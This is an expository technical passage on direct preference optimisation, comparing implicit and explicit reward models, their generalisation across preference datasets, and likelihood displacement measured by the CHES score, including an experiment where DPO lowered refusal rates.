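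Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation, which subtracts an extra margin inside the loss so that pairs keep a strong gradient for longer. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers against a baseline. With the ordinary reference model, their method scored 26.6%, DPO 25.1% and IPO 20.4%, so bounding the margin, as IPO does, did not by itself produce better answers.

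They then damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data and trained on the remaining pairs. Under a newer judge, DPO scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and their method scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With an undamaged reference model, their method scored 34.0% under the same judge. They give no matching DPO score for the undamaged model, so the experiment shows that the extra margin helps a lot when the reference model is bad, but not how much the damage lowered DPO's score.

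## Ranking answers from other preference datasets

The DPO loss leaves the scores of answers outside the training pairs largely undetermined, so those scores depend on how the network extrapolates. Researchers can measure how well it extrapolates by training a model on one preference dataset and checking how well it ranks the answers in another.

DPO's implicit reward can be compared with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. Both can start from the same language model and minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss. If they do, and one ranks unfamiliar answers better than the other, the difference must come from how each computes its score.

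### Six datasets and three models

Lin and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind. They say earlier studies of reward models on unfamiliar data had not compared types of reward model across different tasks. They used six preference datasets. People judged the pairs in four of them: HH-RLHF (conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude), Chatbot Arena (where users compare two models' replies), a set of summaries, and WebGPT (long answers to questions from Reddit). GPT-4 judged the pairs in the other two, UltraFeedback and Nectar, which both collect answers from several models to a broad mix of prompts.

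The researchers started with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, all already tuned to follow instructions, and trained them on HH-RLHF, Arena or UltraFeedback. They tested the trained models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from the other five. For each type of reward, they chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. For DPO, these were two passes through the data and a beta of 0.03. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

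| Model | Trained on | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other five, implicit | Other five, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
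| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons on the training dataset and 95% on the other datasets. The change was clearest for Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, whose implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit reward on familiar data and 2 points less accurate elsewhere. Across all the shifts that Lin and colleagues tested, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 at most.

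Moving to another dataset reduced accuracy far more than choosing the weaker type of reward did. Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy fell by about 13 points with the implicit reward and about 10 with the explicit reward. Part of that drop is probably due to the test data, because some datasets are hard to predict even for a model trained on them. For instance, Gemma-2B reached only 71% on HH-RLHF after training on it.

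There are also exceptions to the 95% figure. Lin and colleagues report all 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set for Gemma-2B, and the implicit reward was ahead in four of them. When trained on Arena, it was ahead by about a point on both UltraFeedback and Nectar. When trained on HH-RLHF, it was ahead by 1.3 points on summaries and very slightly on WebGPT. The 95% must therefore count averages over the test datasets, not single datasets. The implicit reward's largest deficits, of nearly 5 points, came when Gemma-2B was trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar or Arena, and when it was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on WebGPT.

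Changing datasets alters the prompts, answers and judges all at once, so Lin and colleagues also ran two controlled tests with Gemma-2B, using the prompt and answer shifts described earlier. The first test moved from Reddit posts to news articles, and the same group of people judged the summaries of both. The second used new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. When they used each type of reward to label new pairs during iterative training, the explicit reward also produced a better model.

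### Does ranking answers require learning to write them?

The implicit reward may rank answers less accurately because DPO trains the same model to recognise good answers and to write them, whereas an explicit reward model is only trained to recognise them. In many tasks, checking a solution is easier than finding one, a difference that researchers call the generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues (2025) argued that such gaps are the reason DPO usually underperforms RLHF.

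*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this explanation fails for ranking. The implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed since training began, not on how probable the answer is. Suppose the reference model produces a correct solution to a problem once in a billion attempts. If training multiplies the probability of every correct solution by about 148 and leaves the incorrect ones almost unchanged, the learned margin between any correct solution and any incorrect one is about 0.5 at a beta of 0.1. The model then ranks every such pair correctly, but it still produces a correct solution only about once in seven million attempts.

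Their Theorem 1 shows that, in general, a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ without multiplying the total probability of correct answers by more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. A model can therefore rank answers accurately and still write very poor ones, though the theorem doesn't show that DPO training would produce such a model.

To test that, Razin and colleagues used the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. Each prompt described a network of ten points that contained at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen answer listed the points in an order that formed a valid route, and the rejected answer listed them in an order that did not.

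The researchers trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 1,000 of these pairs and tested it on 200 more. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. The researchers then sampled one answer from the DPO-trained model for each training and test prompt, and none was a valid route. Other network sizes, learning rates and values of beta gave similar results.

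The experiment is strong evidence that a model's implicit reward can rank answers well even when the model can't write good ones, at least on one artificial task. It does little to challenge Swamy and colleagues' original argument, which concerns the quality of the answers a trained model writes. Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may contribute to differences in that quality. It also matters that every answer, in training and in testing, is made of the same ten point numbers, so the test contains no unfamiliar words.

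### One training step for each type of reward

Razin and colleagues argue that the real cause is the implicit reward's reliance on particular tokens. Their analysis asks what a single training step on one pair does to the score of some other answer, $y'$, to a prompt $x'$. To keep the algebra manageable, they hold the network's internal representations fixed and train only its last layer. For an explicit reward model, that layer is a vector $u$, and the score is its inner product with the representation $h(x,y)$ of the prompt and answer. After one step the score of the other answer changes by

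$$\Delta r(x',y') = \alpha\,\gamma\,\big\langle h(x',y'),\ h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the gradient weight. The other answer gains if its representation lies closer in direction to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Its wording has no effect except through that representation. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so training on "yes" should also raise the score of "certainly".

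For the implicit reward, the last layer is the unembedding matrix, which turns the representation at each position into a probability for every possible next token. The same kind of step gives

$$\Delta \hat r(x',y') \approx \alpha\,\gamma\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^{w}\,\langle h'_i, h^w_j\rangle - \sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^{l}\,\langle h'_i, h^l_j\rangle\Big]$$

Here $h'_i$ is the representation just before token $i$ of the other answer. The vectors $h^w_j$ and $h^l_j$ are the representations just before token $j$ of the chosen and rejected answers. The formula compares every position in the other answer with every position in the training pair and multiplies each comparison by a token-match coefficient:

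$$\rho_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p_j(a) - p_i(b) + \sum_v p_i(v)\,p_j(v)$$

Here, $a$ is the token at position $i$ of the other answer and $b$ is the token at position $j$ of the training answer. The first term is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same token and 0 if not. The functions $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions.

Suppose the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.4 each at both positions and spreads the rest thinly over many other tokens. If both answers have "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52. If the chosen answer has "yes" and the other has "sure", the coefficient is 0 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.32 = −0.48. The other answer's representation just before the token is the same in both cases, so only the choice of token changes the sign. If that representation aligns with the chosen answer's, the chosen answer's term raises the implicit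 reward of "yes" and lowers that of "sure" by nearly as much. An explicit reward model scores the representation of the complete answer, which differs between "yes" and "sure". If the two representations are similar, though, both scores would tend to move in the same direction.

Words that can replace each other are the most likely to have negative coefficients, because each is probable where the other appears. The sign is reversed for the rejected answer, so lowering one word's probability tends to raise the scores of its synonyms. Training can therefore lower the score of an answer that means the same as the chosen one but shares few of its tokens, and raise the score of a reworded version of the rejected answer.

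This doesn't happen to every paraphrase. Longer answers share many tokens, and each shared token contributes a positive coefficient. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, an answer close in meaning to the chosen one became more likely after one step. Training every layer also changes the representations, which adds terms that are missing from the formula. The analysis identifies a pressure towards relying on tokens, but only experiments can show how strong it is.

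### Unseen answers and unseen prompts

When answers are one token long, a training step on a pair with chosen token $y_w$ and rejected token $y_l$ changes the learned margin of a new pair by $\alpha\,\gamma\,\beta^2\,s\,\langle h(x'), h(x)\rangle$. The inner product measures how similar the two prompts are. The factor $s$ is the number of tokens the two pairs share in the same role, chosen or rejected, minus the number they share in opposite roles. The table shows the value of $s$ when "yes" is the chosen token and "no" the rejected one in the training pair.

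| New pair | Value of $s$ |
|---|---|
| "yes" preferred to "no" | 2 |
| "yes" preferred to "never" | 1 |
| "sure" preferred to "never" | 0 |
| "sure" preferred to "yes" | −1 |
| "no" preferred to "yes" | −2 |

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 2 concerns the middle row. If neither token of a new pair appears as an answer in the training data, $s$ is zero for every training pair. The learned margin then stays at zero, no matter how long training lasts or how well the network represents meaning. If a tie counts as half correct, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50%.

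An explicit reward model can do better under the same conditions. Its vector $u$ gradually turns towards the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected training answers by the widest margin, so the model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the direction will rank new pairs correctly, because that depends on how the pretrained model organises its representations.

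The theorem relies on strong assumptions: the representations stay fixed, every training answer is one token long, both types of reward can fit the training pairs perfectly, and the learning rate is small. Real answers nearly always share some tokens with the training data, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses the opposite extreme, in which the prompts are new but the answers are familiar. Its theoretical setup is based on Anthropic's Persona dataset, a collection of statements that express particular traits or opinions. Each prompt asks the language model whether it would say something like "I prefer to play it safe". Each value, such as risk aversion, has one cluster of statements that express it and another of statements that express the reverse. All prompts in a cluster share the same chosen and rejected answers.

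A new prompt from a cluster seen in training therefore has an $s$ of 2 with every training pair in that cluster, and similar prompts reinforce one another. Im and Li assume that different values correspond to perpendicular directions in the network's representations, which limits interference between them. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the directions for ten personas were nearly perpendicular after they subtracted a component that all the statements shared.

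Under these assumptions, they bound the share of new pairs that the implicit reward misranks after a limited amount of training:

$$\text{error} \le 2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

where $K$ is the number of values and $Q$ is the number of training examples in each cluster. With ten values, the bound falls below 5% at about 880 examples per cluster. With twenty values it takes about 915. The number needed per cluster thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, although the total still slightly more than doubles when the number of values doubles.

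These figures are a poor guide to how much data a developer should collect. With ten values and fewer than about 730 examples per cluster, the bound exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. The theorem also holds only with a certain probability, and Im and Li's simplified lower bound on that probability is negative until each cluster has about 160,000 examples. Each cluster must also be extremely tight. At 880 examples, its spread in any direction can be no more than about 0.001, while the centres of opposite clusters are 2 apart.

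The experiments better support the general trend. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. The learned margin grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and test prompts, whether they trained only the last layer or the whole network. Test error rose almost linearly with the number of personas for Llama and two other models of similar size, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. All the test prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts.

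The two theorems are compatible because they cover different values of $s$. DPO can learn when to prefer one answer seen in training to another, and apply this to new prompts. With fixed representations and one-token answers, it learns nothing about how to rank two answers that were not in the training data. Razin and colleagues regard unseen answers as the more realistic case, and for open-ended questions they are surely right.

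### Reworded, translated and mathematical answers

Razin and colleagues also used prompts from the Persona dataset to test the token explanation when every layer of a network is trained. They wrote four chosen answers that agreed with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected answers that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They then trained four small models on 80 prompts. Both types of reward ranked the original answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts, as we would expect from Im and Li's analysis.

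When the researchers replaced the answers with new ones that had the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%. The implicit reward's accuracy fell to about 2%, so it almost always ranked disagreement higher. Accuracy would be 50% under Theorem 2, but these answers are several tokens long, and the token-match coefficients can then push a ranking in the wrong direction.

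The reversal was probably more extreme because both of the new agreeing answers begin with "My", an opening that only rejected answers had in the training data. Training would have made that opening less likely and so lowered the agreeing answers' scores. This supports the claim that the implicit reward follows tokens, but it also means that 2% is a bad estimate of the effect of ordinary rewording.

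In a larger experiment with real preference data, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand, and 39 had kept their meaning. They also tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of code from two other benchmarks, RewardBench and RewardMATH.

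| Test answers | Implicit accuracy (%) | Explicit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| RewardBench code | 83.0 | 75.4 |

The implicit reward averaged 60.2% across the three reworded sets, and the explicit reward averaged 66.5%. On mathematics and code, the implicit reward scored higher, at 72.0% compared with 62.1%. Razin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward is less robust to changes in wording but does as well or better when the domain changes.

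The first half of that conclusion needs some care, because the explicit reward was already 10.6 points more accurate before anyone reworded the UltraFeedback answers. It stayed ahead on every reworded version, but paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by almost the same amount, 6.7 points for the implicit and 6.5 for the explicit. Translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more, by 9 to 11 points compared with about 3. The implicit reward had less accuracy to lose, since guessing alone would score 50%. Even so, the results show more clearly that the implicit reward is less accurate on every version than that it loses more accuracy when the wording changes.

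Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on the original wording to the same effect. Held-out answers resemble the training answers in content but use different words, so they regard even an ordinary test set as a mild change of wording. This is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because nearly any deficit on familiar material would support it.

Other checks support the explanation more directly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern persisted when the researchers changed the learning rate or beta, when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they based the explicit reward on the average of the answer's token representations instead of the last token's. None of these features can therefore account for the difference.

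They also tested a third type of reward, the probability the language model gives to the token "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. This reward also depends on token probabilities, but the token is the same for every answer. It scored 71.4% on the original UltraFeedback answers and 66.6% on the reworded ones, much like the explicit reward. The trouble seems to come from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own tokens, not from using next-token probabilities in general.

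In the clearest case, Razin and colleagues trained the same six models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, and both types of reward scored about 97% on held-out pairs. On the mathematics problems in RewardBench, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%, hardly better than guessing. The researchers class this as a change of wording because both datasets consist of solutions to mathematics problems. The implicit reward had apparently learned something about how the RewardMATH solutions were written that didn't apply to those in RewardBench.

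When the models trained on RewardMATH ranked general chat answers and code, the implicit reward averaged 51.7% accuracy and the explicit reward 50.5%. These averages are similar, but both are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both types scored below 50% on all four versions of the UltraFeedback answers. They clearly beat guessing only on code, where the implicit reward scored 74.0% and the explicit reward 60.4%.

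### Why the two studies disagree about unfamiliar domains

Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward worse than the explicit reward almost everywhere outside its training data, while Razin and colleagues found it better on mathematics and code. Part of the disagreement comes from what each group counts as a shift. Lin and colleagues mainly tested shifts between datasets of everyday requests, summaries and factual questions. The prompts, the answer-writing models and the judges all change, but the subject matter stays fairly general. Razin and colleagues treat even held-out answers from the same dataset as new wordings, and by that reasoning many of these tests are closer to a change of wording than to a change of domain. The explicit reward's advantage on these tests is therefore consistent with the token explanation.

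Differences in definition do not fully explain the conflict, because both groups trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. Lin and colleagues report results for Gemma-2B on RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of the mathematics and code problems. The table shows these results beside the average of the mathematics and code scores that Razin and colleagues report for their six models.

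| Study | Training data | Approximate number of pairs | Implicit accuracy (%) | Explicit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 71.7 | 83.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 65.0 | 70.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | Arena | 22,000 | 73.6 | 62.0 |
| Razin and colleagues | UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 78.4 | 63.4 |

The two studies get opposite results when UltraFeedback is the training data. Most of the difference comes from the explicit reward, which is almost 20 points less accurate in the study by Razin and colleagues than in the other. The implicit reward's accuracy differs by only about 7 points. It is therefore more important to explain why the explicit reward sometimes does so badly than why the implicit reward does well on mathematics and code.

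The amount of training data is a plausible reason. Razin and colleagues used about a fiftieth as many pairs from the same dataset as Lin and colleagues. An explicit reward model has to learn a new scoring direction from its training pairs. Many directions will fit 2,000 pairs of general answers equally well, and some of those may be unrelated to whether a proof or program is correct. The explicit reward's score of 51.3% on RewardBench mathematics is consistent with such a direction. Lin and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because the implicit reward won on reasoning, by almost 12 points, only after training on Arena, their smallest dataset.

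More data could also explain why the two studies disagree about accuracy on the training distribution. Lin and colleagues found the two types of reward about equally accurate there, whereas Razin and colleagues found the explicit reward more accurate for every model they trained on UltraFeedback. If the implicit reward learns mainly about tokens it has seen, a larger dataset should help by covering more of the tokens that appear in test answers.

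This remains a conjecture, since the studies also differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues made one pass through the data for the explicit reward and two for DPO. Razin and colleagues made five for both, until each type ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. They also used a beta of 0.01 instead of 0.03, newer models, and only problems that fit within 512 tokens. Arena differs from the other training sets in content as well as size. Training both types of reward on 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 pairs from a single dataset would isolate the effect of quantity.

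The implicit reward's success on mathematics is also narrower than it appears from the average. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 22 points higher than the explicit reward on RewardBench's mathematics problems, but the two were level on RewardMATH. If it had become better at recognising correct mathematics in general, it should have been ahead on both. Something specific to the RewardBench answers, such as a difference in style between the correct and incorrect solutions, may have helped it. The advantage on code is harder to dismiss because it appeared after training on either dataset.

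Both studies, which used models of up to 8 billion parameters, support using an explicit reward model to score new answers to everyday requests. For mathematics and code, a developer would do better to test both types of reward model on a sample of the actual task, because which type performs better depends on the training data and differs even between two sets of mathematics problems.

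## Training on pairs whose two answers are nearly alike

A model can learn to rank a pair correctly while becoming less likely to write either answer. Suppose training moves the chosen answer's log-probability from −50 to −60 and the rejected answer's from −52 to −82. The log-ratios are then −10 and −30, so at a beta of 0.1 the learned margin is 2 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.127. But the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less likely.

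How much this likelihood displacement matters depends on which answers gain the lost probability, and the three-answer example showed that the loss doesn't determine this. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens long, its typical probability per token has only fallen from about 61% to 55%, and the model may have shifted probability to close paraphrases. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign when the answers that gain are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic when they are much worse. They trace displacement largely to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations.

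### How one update can lower both probabilities

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what a single DPO step does to each answer. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that would raise each one fastest. To a first approximation, the step changes them by

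$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times beta times the gradient weight. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

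Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one. If their inner product is 2, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by $2C$ and the rejected answer's falls by $7C$, as intended. If it is 5, both log-probabilities fall, the chosen answer's by $C$ and the rejected answer's by $4C$. The gap still widens by $3C$, so the loss goes down.

The inner product of the two answers' gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so the chosen answer's probability can fall only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient, however similar the answers are. If the chosen answer has the longer gradient, strong overlap can make both answers more likely, which is a problem when the rejected answer is dangerous. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the longer gradient. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on summaries of Reddit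 posts, DPO tended to lower both probabilities.

Their analysis also shows which words in an answer lose probability. When two answers differ in only one word, their effects on the words before it are equal and opposite, so they cancel out. The differing word in the chosen answer becomes more likely, but the shared words after it become less likely if the model gives them a higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one.

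If every position has its own adjustable scores for the next word, the chosen word's log-probability rises by $C$ when the model gives the two differing words equal probability. Consider a later word that has one alternative, with a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.8 after the rejected one. Its log-probability falls by only $0.02C$, so fifty such words would cancel the gain. But if the model already gives the chosen word 99% and the rejected word 1%, the gain is also only $0.02C$, and one such word cancels it. Near-identical pairs are therefore most prone to displacement when the model has little left to learn from them.

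To test the prediction, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. Its probability fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The two answers' gradients were nearly parallel on some of the shared words but pointed in opposing directions on "positive" and "negative".

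### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Displacement also occurs when each answer is a single token, so shared endings can't be the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on yes-or-no prompts from the Persona dataset to prefer one such answer to another. After a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, each run used a single prompt for 100 steps. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over up to ten runs.

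| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Unwanted tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

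When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability shifted to variants of the chosen token, such as lower-case "yes". The unwanted gains occurred when the two tokens meant nearly the same thing.

Most of these reversals were brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" rose in all eight runs with a steadily falling loss, gaining an average of 40 percentage points in the first five steps. By step 25, variants of "no" had the largest gains. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was among the three fastest-rising tokens in only two of ten runs, where it gained less than a point, and "No" had gained 84 points after 100 steps. The experiment shows that training towards "No" can produce "Yes" on the way, but not that the model settles on "Yes". Even a temporary reversal matters because real training makes only a few passes over each pair.

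The explanation lies in the unembedding matrix, which contains a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The token's score, called a logit, is the inner product of $W_z$ with the prompt's internal vector $h$, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A DPO step moves $h$ along the difference between the two tokens' vectors, $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, because that is the direction in which the gap between their logits grows fastest. Every other token's logit then changes in proportion to

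$$\langle W_z,\ W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

Suppose each word's vector has two coordinates, one for how affirmative the word is and one for how mild. Let "No" be (−1, 0.5), "Never" (−2, −0.5) and "Yes" (1, 0.5). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 1), which is more affirmative and milder. If $h$ moves by that amount, the logit of "Never" falls by 2.5 and that of "No" by 0.5, while that of "Yes" rises by 1.5. If "Never" began with a probability of 5%, "No" with 85% and "Yes" with 10%, they end with 0.4%, 53% and 46%. The update has made "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it has also more than quadrupled the probability of "Yes".

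For the chosen token, Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$m - (1 - p_w + p_l)\,\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l}\rangle - \sum_{z} p_z\, \langle W_z,\ W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

where $p_w$, $p_l$ and $p_z$ are current probabilities and the sum runs over all other tokens. The term $m$ is never negative and pushes the chosen token up. The next term pulls it down when the two tokens' vectors are similar. The last pulls it down when other likely tokens lie in the direction of the difference, as "Yes" does in the example. In Gemma-2B, the difference between "No" and "Never" had a length of only 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it, so moving $h$ that way hardly moved it towards "No" at all.

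A derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) generalises this. It represents each answer as a list of features and shows that the DPO update points from the rejected answer's features towards the chosen answer's. On the first step, an answer gains probability only if it lies further in that direction than the model's average answer. The chosen answer always lies further in that direction than the rejected one, but when the two are similar, it may still fall short of the average.

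### The CHES score

Answers of many tokens add a second source of displacement, which depends on the representations along the whole text. Razin and colleagues' theorem for this case compares every position in one answer with every position in the other and weights each comparison by the token-match coefficient described earlier. Across the models and datasets they checked, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive on average. Setting them all to 1 gives a much simpler quantity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

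$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2, \qquad H = \sum_{k} h_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the model's final internal vector before it produces token $k$ of an answer, so $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those vectors over the chosen and rejected answers. The inner product $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle$ is large when the two sums are long and point the same way, and it represents how much the rejected answer lowers the chosen answer's probability during training. The squared length $\lVert H_w\rVert^2$ represents how much the chosen answer raises its own probability. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

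The formula matches the condition for gradient entanglement, with sums of internal vectors in place of gradients. The score also depends on which answer is labelled as chosen. If $H_w$ is (3, 1) and $H_l$ is (5, 2), the score is 17 − 10 = 7, but swapping the labels gives 17 − 29 = −12. A positive score requires the rejected answer's summed vector to be longer than the chosen answer's, so "similarity" is a slightly misleading name.

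Each extra token in the rejected answer usually raises the score, because the inner products between the two answers' vectors are usually positive. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of them were. Razin and colleagues therefore define a length-normalised version, which replaces each sum with an average over the answer's tokens.

They tested the original score on pairs from UltraFeedback and from AlpacaFarm, another collection of general instructions. For each model they ranked the pairs by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They ran DPO on each subset separately. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen answers lost a lot of probability in the highest-scoring subset and gained some in the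 lowest.

Two simpler measures, edit distance and the inner product of the two answers' last internal vectors, did not predict displacement. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, and Pal and colleagues had proposed it in 2024 as a warning sign. In almost every subset built from these measures, the chosen answers became more likely, however similar the two answers were. Edit distance may still matter for pairs that differ in one or two words, like those in the sentiment test, but few pairs in UltraFeedback are that close.

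Differences in length may explain part of this result. In the paper's high-scoring examples, the rejected answer is usually much longer than the chosen one. One low-scoring example pairs a 508-token recipe for crab bisque with a 16-token reply that contains no recipe. Both the CHES score and the change in log-probability add up over tokens, so ranking pairs by length difference alone might have predicted displacement quite well, but the experiment didn't test this. It shows that CHES finds the pairs that cause displacement, but not that they cause it because their answers have similar content.

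### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The most worrying result concerns safety. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests, and tried to make them refuse more often. They used prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should decline, and sampled two answers to each from the model itself. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both answers were refusals, or neither was, the one that a reward model scored higher was preferred.

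After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training targeted only refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" and "Never", since training on each one lowers the probability of a good refusal. A model that already behaves well will often produce such pairs, so they can accumulate over repeated rounds of training. Training on only the pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training on only the pairs with two compliant answers.

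Picking the winner at random in tied pairs gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences did not cause the drop. This result also limits what the theory can explain. If two refusals come from the same model and the winner is random, the differences between them have no consistent direction and should cancel out on average at the start of training. The harm must then build up through the individual updates. Large updates might make this worse, and the learning rate here was the highest that trained stably, fifty times the rate in the one-token experiment. It is unclear how much the drop depends on the learning rate.

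### Choosing different pairs

Razin and colleagues compared two changes to the data with one change to the loss. The first was to filter the original pairs, keeping the 5% with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The second was to build a "gold" dataset in which every pair contained one refusal and one compliant answer, both written by other models and labelled by people. The third was to add a supervised term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. The table shows the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability.

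| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that filtering improved refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen answers still lost a lot of probability. The filter mostly removes pairs whose two answers are of the same kind, and the remaining pairs tend to contrast a refusal with a compliant answer. Probability that leaves the chosen refusal then presumably goes to other refusals. So where the probability went mattered more than how much the chosen answers lost, and a developer who tracked only the log-probability of the chosen answers would have wrongly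 preferred the supervised term.

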